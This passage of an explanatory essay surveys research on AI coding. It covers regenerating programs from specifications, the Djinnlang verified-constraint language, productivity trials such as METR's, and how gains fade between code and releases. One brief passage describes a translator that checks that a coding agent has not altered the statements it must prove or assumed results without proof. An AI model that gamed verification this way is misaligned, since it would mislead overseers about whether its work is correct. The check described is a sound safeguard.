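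Newer models may vary less from run to run. Over three runs of the web-development benchmark *EvoWeb* (2026), Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

The best results come from exact specifications. Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, used two, one for pricing orders and one for deciding whether a user may perform an action. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote ten programs from each, without seeing any earlier version, in LLVM's intermediate representation, a low-level notation that compilers use on the way to machine code and that few people would want to maintain. All twenty programs passed all their test cases, just over 1,000 per program.

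The pricing specification shows how much somebody had to decide beforehand. It fixes the discount thresholds and tax rates, and requires whole numbers of cents and an error message for an unknown tax jurisdiction. Its rounding rule takes half a cent to the nearest even cent. On a $2.00 order in California, at the specification's rate of 7.25%, the tax is exactly 14.5 cents, which the rule rounds to 14, though most people would round it to 15. Somebody who asked only for sales tax would have left the rounding to the model.

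Ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26%, and Di Santi acknowledges that a larger set of trials is needed. The programs were also single functions that stored no data. If a shop replaces the code that handles its customer records, the new code has to work with the records the old code saved, and Di Santi treats this as an unsolved problem.

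In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), two researchers at Meta, tested regeneration on 72 real tasks that developers had completed by talking to an AI agent. A model condensed each conversation and its code into a prose specification, and a second agent rebuilt the work from that specification without seeing the conversation or the code. The rebuilt versions averaged 5.06 on a scale of 0 to 6 that combines tests, checks of particular behaviours and an AI judge's verdict. The average rose to 5.74 after the researchers' system had repeatedly improved the specifications.

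In one case the second agent also worked from the summary the developer had written for colleagues. The summary was clear but left out several exact rules, and the version rebuilt from it didn't compile and scored 0.5. The agent scored 6 when it worked from the full specification. An average of 5.74 would be excellent for a colleague taking over somebody's work but poor for a compiler, whose users expect every program to keep its meaning.

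The length of a sufficient specification varies widely. Paltenghi and Chandra's were on average 5.6 times shorter than the code changes they described, partly because the agent could look up the rest in the surrounding project. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, specified a small coding agent in 926 words. Claude Code built the agent, which then built a second version of itself from the same text. Monperrus checked both by hand. In an experiment by Bartz-Beielstein, described in Treude's *Disposable Implementations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a deleted 239-line module three times, and each version passed all 37 checks. The records that the model worked from, including the code for the checks, came to 805 lines, 3.4 times the length of the module.

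Treude also gives a hypothetical example of what such records can miss. After an incident, a programmer adds a safeguard that retries failed transactions, and nobody documents or tests it. The next regenerated version passes every check but lacks the safeguard. Naur would have said that the safeguard belonged to the original team's theory of the program. A team that edits its old code may keep such safeguards without remembering why they are there.

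Böckeler tried using specifications as the source. For *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), she used Tessl's tool, which marks each code file as not to be edited with a comment at the top. When she generated code several times from one specification, the results differed. Making the specification more specific made the results more repeatable, but it also reminded her how hard it is to write a complete one. Years earlier, she had worked on projects that generated code from formal diagrams and models. That approach never caught on for business software, in her view because it had too much overhead and too many constraints. She worries that generating code from specifications could combine the inflexibility of that approach with the non-determinism of language models.

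Di Santi draws the opposite lesson from GeneXus, a commercial system whose users maintained a formal description of their business and never read the COBOL or Java it generated. GeneXus generated a limited range of business applications with a fixed, deterministic generator. A language model can write almost any kind of program, so somebody has to check its output separately, and the strictest check available is a proof. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, also concludes that separate checking is needed whenever a model rewrites code.

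### Djinnlang and the single permitted answer

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, three computer scientists at Harvard, presented a language in September 2026 that leaves the model no choice about a program's output. The programmer writes only constraints. This is the complete source of their function for finding the largest number in a list, with the variables renamed:

```
func max(numbers: seq<int>) -> largest: int
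requires |numbers| >= 1:
    largest in numbers
    for n in numbers:
        n <= largest
```

The line that starts with `requires` limits the input to lists that contain at least one number. The remaining lines describe the output, `largest`. It must be in the list, and every number `n` in the list must be less than or equal to it. The word `for` here means "for every" and is not an instruction to go through the list step by step.

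Djinnlang accepts this function only if the model can prove two things about it. Write pre(*x*) for the condition on an input *x*, and q(*x*, *r*) for the statement that the output *r* satisfies all the constraints. The unambiguity condition is

∀*x*, *r*₁, *r*₂: pre(*x*) ∧ q(*x*, *r*₁) ∧ q(*x*, *r*₂) ⟹ *r*₁ = *r*₂

In words, if two outputs both satisfy the constraints for the same valid input, they are the same output. The existence condition is

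∀*x*: pre(*x*) ⟹ ∃*r*: q(*x*, *r*)

which means that every valid input has at least one acceptable output. If both hold, each valid input has exactly one.

To prove that the specification of `max` is unambiguous, suppose *r*₁ and *r*₂ both qualify. Both are in the list, so each is at most the other, and they are equal. An acceptable output exists because any non-empty list of whole numbers has a largest member. If the programmer had forgotten `largest in numbers`, then for the list 3, 7 the outputs 7, 8 and 1,000 would all be acceptable, and the unambiguity proof would fail. If they had forgotten to rule out empty lists, an empty list would have no acceptable output, and the existence proof would fail.

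A conventional program, the translator, turns the constraints into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and leaves blanks for the code and the proofs. An agent such as Claude Code fills them in. The translator then checks that the agent hasn't altered the statements it had to prove or used Dafny's commands for assuming a result without proof, and Dafny checks the code and proofs. If a check fails, the agent receives the error messages and tries again. All programs that pass must give the same outputs for the same inputs, so nobody needs to read the code to know what it computes.

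Henniger and colleagues tested this on a Sudoku solver, a file compressor based on LZ77, and an interpreter for a small programming language. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each supplied everything the verifier required, 256 items in all. The table gives line counts for each specification and for the first accepted solutions.

| Program | Specification | Claude's code | Claude's proofs | GPT's code | GPT's proofs |
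|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 303 | 929 | 76 | 348 |
| LZ77 compressor | 81 | 448 | 2,339 | 72 | 206 |
| Interpreter | 166 | 257 | 655 | 187 | 395 |

Claude took about 21 hours and cost $1,026 at list prices, including a round spent speeding up the programs. The compressor alone took 6.3 hours and cost $236 before that round, which is expensive for compiling 81 lines. GPT finished all three programs in 33 minutes for an estimated $47, but they ran much more slowly. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, its improved solver took 47.8 seconds, while Claude's took 0.13. GPT's first compressor ran out of stack memory and crashed on the speed tests, even though Dafny had accepted its proofs. Those proofs cover the correctness of the output, not the time or memory a program uses.

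The translator is itself a Djinnlang program, the largest so far. Its specification has 4,088 lines, and GPT-6 Astra wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof to satisfy it, at an estimated cost of $1,950. While Henniger and colleagues were drafting the specification, failed proofs exposed four mistakes in it.

These figures partly support Hotz's complaint about wordiness. The compressor's specification is longer than GPT's code for it, and the translator's specification is almost as long as its code, though Henniger and colleagues repeated themselves on purpose so that the verifier could catch contradictions. But a specification has an advantage over code of the same length, because a programmer can replace a slow algorithm with a fast one without changing the specification.

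Djinnlang cannot check whether a specification expresses what its writer meant. If the programmer types `n >= largest` instead of `n <= largest`, the function returns the smallest number in the list, and both conditions still hold. The language also can't describe programs whose parts run at the same time and share data. If the model fails to find a proof, the programmer may not learn whether the specification is impossible to meet, the proof is hard or the model is too weak, although this didn't happen with any of the four programs. The user still has to trust Dafny, the translator and the code that connects the program to the outside world.

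### When the comparison holds

The comparison with a compiler holds when a specification fixes all the behaviour users care about and a reliable check rejects every program that departs from it. Most prompts meet neither condition, so a team that writes software by talking to an agent is right to keep the code. A detailed prose specification with thorough tests comes close for self-contained functions such as Di Santi's pricing engine. Djinnlang forces the writer to specify all the behaviour users care about, and it reliably rejects programs whose outputs depart from the specification.

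How much work this takes depends on the program. The shop's pricing rules are a good candidate for formal specification, since the shop needs to decide them exactly anyway and a mistake affects every order. Its password-reset page is a bad candidate because the page has to reply after the same delay whether or not the account exists, and Djinnlang cannot express rules about timing. The page also has to send email and store codes in a database that outlives any version of the program, and somebody has to approve the look and wording. A formal specification could cover the expiry time and the rule that a link works only once, but the team would then have to maintain that specification alongside ordinary code for the rest.

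The price of the proofs may fall quickly, given that the same three programs cost more than twenty times as much with one current model as with another. But the shop would still have to decide how half a cent rounds, whether a link lasts ten minutes or a day, and everything else the specification must cover. For a program that people use for years and seldom change, that work may well cost less than maintaining code. If users change their minds every week, editing the code will often be cheaper, because each change would otherwise require revising the specification and paying for new proofs.

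## How much faster developers work with AI

To calculate the overall gain with Amdahl's law, we first need to know how much AI speeds up coding. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2022, mostly by comparing how long developers take to do similar work with and without AI. Their trials usually time a whole task, including reading the existing code, testing, and sometimes fixing what reviewers object to, so the results measure the gain on a small job rather than the speed of typing code alone.

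### Trials of autocomplete

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, just before it went on general sale. They hired 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, the tool and a one-minute video about it. Each programmer had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that passed twelve tests they could see. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

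Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. That is 56% less time, or 2.3 times the speed. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in time, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 21% to 89%. Writing a server suited the tool, since the programmers started almost from nothing and the model's training data probably included many similar servers. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The researchers did not examine the quality of the code.

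*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google experiment that was closer to ordinary work. The researchers gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task, with or without three AI features. They estimate that AI cut the time by about 21%, but describe the confidence interval as large.

The biggest experiments took place at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer between 2022 and 2023. Microsoft and Accenture gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers, while the manufacturer gave it to some teams weeks before others. Developers did their normal work throughout. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined the data on 4,867 developers and counted completed pull requests per week.

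Many developers with access to Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those with access had signed up after two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails, sent more than five months into the experiment. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference in output between developers with and without access to estimate the effect on people who actually used the tool. For example, if access raises a group's output by 10% and 40% of the group use the tool, the gain per user is about 25%.

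Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The estimate is imprecise even with thousands of developers because output varies so much. Microsoft's developers averaged fewer than one pull request a week, and in most weeks a given developer completed none. At that rate, a 26% gain means one extra pull request every four or five weeks. Pull requests can shrink, as commits can, though they argue that each company's habits keep pull request size fairly stable.

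### AI-written Python on GitHub

These experiments recorded who had access to a tool, but access is a poor measure of how much of the code came from it. In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, January 2026), Daniotti et al. (2026) estimated that share from the code itself. They collected human-written Python functions, mostly from 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. They trained a classifier on both sets to recognise AI-written code, then ran it on five million functions from GitHub. It attributed to AI about 29% of the Python functions that American developers were writing by the end of 2024.

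Daniotti's team then compared each developer's output from quarter to quarter. Going from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The gain came entirely from senior developers, whose commits rose 6.2%. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for more of their code than veterans (37% against 27%) but showed no significant benefit. Peng's and Cui's teams had both found larger gains among less experienced developers. Daniotti's team suggests that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes, but the studies differ in so many ways that the conflict remains unresolved.

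The 3.6% estimate is probably too low, because the classifier's errors blur the difference between heavy and light users. The team calculated from other researchers' experiments that the same level of use should raise productivity by 6% to 16%. All of these figures predate the arrival of interactive agents in early 2025.

### Sixteen developers and a coin

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran the trial behind George Hotz's remark that AI coding saves nobody time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated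 coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI.

One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences. The function wrongly counted each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. A coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. Developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so using AI to split work into smaller pieces or produce longer code could not improve the result. Each developer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so differences in skill between developers could not be mistaken for an effect of AI.

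In METR's study, developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer on those where AI was allowed. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so it barely excludes zero. At the 19% rate, a job that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. The developers' forecasts before the study implied about 1 hour 31 minutes for the same job, and their estimates afterward implied about 1 hour 36 minutes. Economists and machine-learning experts consulted by METR had expected AI to save even more time than the developers did.

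The setting explains much of the slowdown. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They also said the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, which is close to what Naur meant by a program's theory. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code, which is mostly what Cherny's audience of founders worked on.

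Screen recordings showed that the extra time went to prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI.

### Why felt speed is a poor guide

The developers could usually predict which tasks would take longest, with or without AI. But they misjudged how much AI affected their speed, even after using it for weeks. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to think it was faster, but METR found mixed evidence for this explanation.

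The freelancers in the Copilot trial made the opposite mistake, estimating an average gain of 35% when the measured gain was 56%. Subtracting a standard amount therefore won't correct self-reported gains, and a developer's sincere report of working twice as fast is weak evidence of their actual speed.

### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as open-source developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It signed up 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, warned in February that the data gave an unreliable picture of what the tools could do. METR (2026) published the estimates all the same, and they appear here beside the earlier result:

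| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. Both of the later intervals include zero, so either group might have gained nothing. Some people still announced that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, a figure that comes from ten developers. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) was written to correct that claim.

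METR's main worry was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. The study requires developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work that way. Those who refuse are probably the ones who gain most from AI, so their absence makes the measured gain too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse and lowered the estimate further.

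Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Even a few such omissions can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts four of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the rest. The ten tasks take 20 hours by hand and 14 with AI, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial would show no saving.

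Some developers submitted tasks but didn't finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. If people give up on the slowest tasks, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is, which again understates the speedup from AI.

Running agents in parallel makes the measured times doubtful, and the direction of the error is harder to guess. Developers often turn to something unrelated while an agent runs. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slower than it is, while counting only the time spent prompting may leave out the effort of returning to the problem. The finished work also differed between the two conditions, for instance in the number of tests and the amount of documentation, so the times don't always measure equivalent work.

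METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound and that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It described the data as only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger TFD estimated how much the missing tasks might matter. The pooled published data showed a 6% reduction in time. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the best cases in the data, TFD estimated a reduction of roughly 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large gains, but the method can't account for tasks unlike any that people submitted, such as one that AI cuts from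 20 hours to two, a 90% saving.

### What 349 technical workers reported

With the trial in difficulty, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, and published the results in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For questions about the value of their work, the median reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. One version asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

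Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. If a researcher spends four days on ordinary work and one day having an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken ten days by hand, they do 14 days' work in five, a speed-up of 2.8 times. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as two days of ordinary work, the week produces six days' worth of value, a gain of 1.2 times. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure for this reason.

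METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards the view that knowing about the 2025 trial made their answers more accurate. That knowledge may also have made them overcorrect, or their work may leave less room than other people's to switch to tasks where AI helps most.

There are other reasons to discount the answers. METR relied heavily on its own contacts and on cold emails, about 2% of which got a response, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. It also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see the resulting work for two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

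Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. The 16 developers believed nearly the same about themselves at about that time, though AI was slowing them down. In that trial, the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's threefold speed-up by 1.5 would leave a twofold one, but this is only an illustration, since the respondents did different work with better tools and nobody timed them.

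### Estimates for the tools of 2026

The speedup can also be estimated from output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who notes that some colleagues disagree, estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output. The simplest standard model assumes that code and other work can partly replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 1). In that model, if coding took half the time before AI and nothing else got faster, output rises to 2.8 times its earlier level, the square root of eight.

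This would be impossible under Amdahl's law. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, instant coding could at most double both the output and the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of it is padded or barely useful. Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.8 reduces the eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold and the gain in output to about twofold. Kwa also lists marginal projects by METR colleagues, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. His central estimate is about 2.5, for a company whose staff are unusually expert users of their own product.

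The newest trial is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same script, which gives an AI model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large difference between two models in use in the same year, but it comes from one task in which progress is easy to measure, and nobody worked without AI.

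METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the company's models improve, not how fast a developer finishes a task. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the estimate as about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. The gains at ordinary companies look more modest. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that agents raised pull requests by 23% across 718 firms, but this average includes employees who made little use of the tools.

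AI probably slowed experienced developers down in early 2025 when they worked on large projects they knew well, but sped them up within a year. In early 2026, they may typically have completed tasks about 1.25 to 2 times as fast with AI as without it. The lower figure is based on adjusted trial results and the upper on self-reports, adjusted downward. The tools have improved a good deal since, so the gain is probably larger now, and larger still on small new programs. Little evidence beyond individual testimony supports a typical tenfold gain. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial comparing work with late-2026 agents to work without AI.

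### Why the cleanest trial has become hard to run

Even with autocomplete, there were signs that developers would resist working without AI for a study. Microsoft ended its Copilot experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the group without the tool were asking for it. The better the tools, the more time developers lose by working without them. At METR's reduced rate of $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with an agent and 20 by hand costs $100 to time with the agent and $1,000 without it. The developer must also be willing to spend the 20 hours.

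METR has considered several ways around this, all with drawbacks. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept random assignment, but they cost more and cover less work. Giving everyone the same task prevents developers from withholding the ones AI does best, but it is less realistic than letting them work on their own projects. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it also prevents withholding, but more people would refuse to join, and the study would need more participants to detect the same effect. Comparing two models, as the November pilot did, means nobody has to work without AI. It can show how quickly the tools are improving, but not how much faster developers work with AI than without it.

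All of these designs also work poorly for programs that people wouldn't have built by hand, like the researcher's dashboard. A trial can time the hand-built version of such a program only by paying somebody to build it.

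## How much of the gain reaches released software

Trials such as METR's measure only the time until a developer finishes a task. Customers don't benefit until the change has been reviewed, merged into the main program and released, and a tool that writes code may not speed up any of those steps. Two large studies from 2026 also measured later stages. Demirer and colleagues counted what more than 100,000 developers on GitHub produced at each stage, from lines of code to releases. Chen and Stratton tracked 718 companies, from the code their engineers wrote to the tasks they completed. In both studies, about half or more of the gain had disappeared by the last stage.

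### From lines of code to releases

People often take up a new tool at the start of a busy stretch, when their output would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each new user of an AI tool with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier and had been about as active in the weeks before it. They went back a year because many developers in 2025 used AI without leaving a trace on GitHub, and comparing new users with them would have hidden part of the effect. They measured each person's weekly output against their own average for the eleven weeks before the start date, then compared the two members of each pair. The table gives the difference in weeks 21 to 30, after the initial experimenting had died down.

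| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3× |

The gain shrinks at almost every step toward release. Developers with interactive agents made 109% more commits but published only 20% more releases, so the gain in releases was less than a fifth of the gain in commits. Autonomous agents are an exception at the pull request step, probably because they open pull requests themselves. There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they couldn't publish releases.

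Demirer and colleagues get the last column by adding the three effects, so increases of 10% and 20% in releases give 1.3 times as many. But the autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the others from people who took up agents in 2025, so no single group of developers was observed producing 17.3 times as much code.

The percentages are also averages of each person's own change, so the least active people count as much as the most active. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so total output probably rose by less than the table suggests.

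Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates line counts. Demirer and colleagues accept this but point out that wordiness can't inflate the number of commits or releases. They also checked whether developers had started splitting their work into smaller commits, and found that lines per commit had not fallen.

To see whether busy spells still inflated the results, the team ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed no lasting rise in commits. Those who adopted Docker, which packages programs to run the same way on different computers, made about 23% more commits, though some of that may be a real benefit of Docker. The increase for interactive agents was much larger, at 109%.

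The releases row is the weakest part of the table. It covers only developers who had published a release in the eleven weeks before they adopted the tool, which for Claude Code means 2,800 of about 17,300 people. This excludes anyone who published their first release thanks to an agent. The 20% figure also combines very different results, with 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for both GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex.

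Releases also vary in how much new software they contain. If a team publishes every second Friday and an agent doubles the number of features in each version, its release count stays the same. Many online services deploy changes throughout the day and never publish a numbered release on GitHub. The amount of new software reaching users may therefore have grown by more than 20%.

### A chain of complements

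Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model of production in six stages, one for each row of the table. The first stage is writing lines of code. Every later stage combines what arrives from the stage below with effort at that stage, such as checking, coordinating and making design decisions. If *x* is what arrives and *e* is the effort, the stage's output is

`y = [α·x^ρ + (1 − α)·e^ρ]^(1/ρ)`, with `ρ = (σ − 1)/σ`

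Here *α* sets the relative weights of the two inputs, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between them. When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so an input's term in the bracket shrinks as the input grows. With *ρ* at −3, doubling *x* cuts its term to an eighth. The effort term doesn't change, so it comes to dominate the result, which is how the formula represents a bottleneck.

Now suppose AI multiplies what arrives by a factor *A* while people put in the same effort as before. Before the change, the first term made up some share of the bracket, which Demirer and colleagues call *θ*. That term is now *A*^*ρ* times its old size and the other hasn't changed, so dividing the new output by the old one gives

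`new output / old output = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)`

For small increases, the share *θ* is also the percentage by which the stage's output rises for each one percent increase in what arrives.

If, for illustration, *θ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 0.25, as the team estimates, then *ρ* is −3. If AI doubles the amount of code, *A*^*ρ* is one eighth. The bracket is then 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5, or 0.5625, which raised to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so the next stage produces 21% more. With unlimited code, the first term vanishes, the bracket is 0.5, and the next stage produces 26% more. The first doubling therefore provides most of the gain possible from any amount of extra code. In the stage after that, the 21% gain shrinks to 9% and the 26% gain to 10%.

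The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity *σ*. With *θ* still at 0.5, unlimited code would double the next stage's output if *σ* were 0.5 and raise it eightfold if *σ* were 0.75. If *σ* is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

The estimate of 0.25 comes from autocomplete alone, because that tool helps only with writing lines and so enters the chain at a single point. Demirer and colleagues fed its 228% gain in lines into the formula and looked for the pair of values, assumed to be the same at every stage, that best reproduced the gains at the five later ones. The best fit was a *σ* of about 0.25 and a *θ* of about 0.75. Working the formula through with those values gives these predictions:

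| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured | Interactive agents, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The model fits the autocomplete results fairly well, though it has two adjustable parameters and only five results to match. For interactive agents, it estimates what the gains would have been if the agents had helped only with writing lines of code. The actual gains were much larger at every later stage, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the help agents give with packaging and explaining changes.

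In the model, with these values, even unlimited code at the first stage raises releases by only about 9%, a limit autocomplete had already reached in 2022. On this account, nearly all further gains have to come from help with the later stages.

The model holds people's effort at each later stage fixed, although a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. Under Amdahl's law, people can use the saved hours on any part of the work. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge the simplification, describe their production function as highly stylised and call the calibration suggestive. The idea that the stages are complements is better supported than the exact figure of 0.25.

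### What automating a later stage would change

In the full model, AI can also contribute to the effort at a stage. It can make a person more productive, for instance by summarising a change for the reviewer, or it can do the work itself for a person to check. In the second case, the model counts only the AI output that somebody has had time to check. Better AI helps by producing work that takes less time to check, and full automation means that nobody needs to check it.

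In the illustration, suppose the two stages after coding are review and release. With unlimited code and the same human effort, the team gets 26% more reviewed changes and 10% more releases. If AI then fully automates review, reviewed changes become unlimited too, and releases rise to 26% above their original level. The remaining human work at the release stage now sets the limit, which disappears only when AI automates that work as well.

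The same calculation with the fitted values gives a larger difference. Unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%, while unlimited finished pull requests would raise them by about 32%. Partial help at a late stage can also have a large effect because the formula has constant returns. If AI doubles both the code that arrives and the amount reviewers can process, the output of review doubles.

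Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow because each generation of tools has moved further along the steps from coding to release.

### More apps and no more use

The team also checked whether the extra software showed up where customers look for it. New apps on Apple's App Store numbered 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, though that rise began in 2024, before agents. New apps on Google Play fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

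Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings (on Apple's store) or downloads (on Google's two stores) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024 on the two phone stores and kept falling for Chrome extensions. A larger share of new apps also found almost no audience. The share of Apple apps that collected fewer than ten ratings in three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

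They offer two explanations but can't tell which is right. The new apps may be poor, because testing, polishing and adapting a product to its users still take as much work as before. Or the apps may be fine, but people have limited time for apps and find new ones through the same few search rankings and recommendations. The agents had also been around for barely a year when the data ended, and a good product can take longer than that to catch on.

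The evidence does make a wave of popular new apps unlikely. Demirer and colleagues also rule out the possibility that people benefited by finding apps that suited them better, because the share of new apps that reached even a small audience of at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. That seems too strong, since the number of new apps grew from 40,000 to 100,000 a month. If those shares held throughout the surge, the number of new apps that found a small audience rose from 8,400 to 14,000 a month.

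App stores are also a poor place to look for some of the most likely gains. A booking program that an agent builds for one hair salon may never appear in a store, and if it does, it will count as a failure. Demirer and colleagues note that their data exclude software that companies buy or build for internal use, which is a very large part of the market.

### Inside 718 companies

Chen and Stratton's study covers much of that missing part. Jellyfish, a firm whose software helps companies track their engineering teams' work, gave them anonymised records of about 300 million events at its customers between January 2021 and March 2026. The records include code on GitHub, calendar entries, and tasks in Jira, a program many companies use to assign and track work.

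The companies adopted AI tools at different times. Before buying one, a company usually has to gather information, get approval from its security and legal staff and run a small pilot. Chen and Stratton argue that how long this takes has little to do with how fast the company is growing. They therefore compare the change at companies that had adopted a tool with the change over the same months at companies that had not yet, which economists call a staggered difference-in-differences design. If pull requests rise from 100 to 130 a month at a company with the tool and from 100 to 107 at one without it, the estimated effect of the tool is 23 of the extra 30.

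AI assistants (autocomplete and chatbots) raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the effect on commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they cover a company's whole staff.

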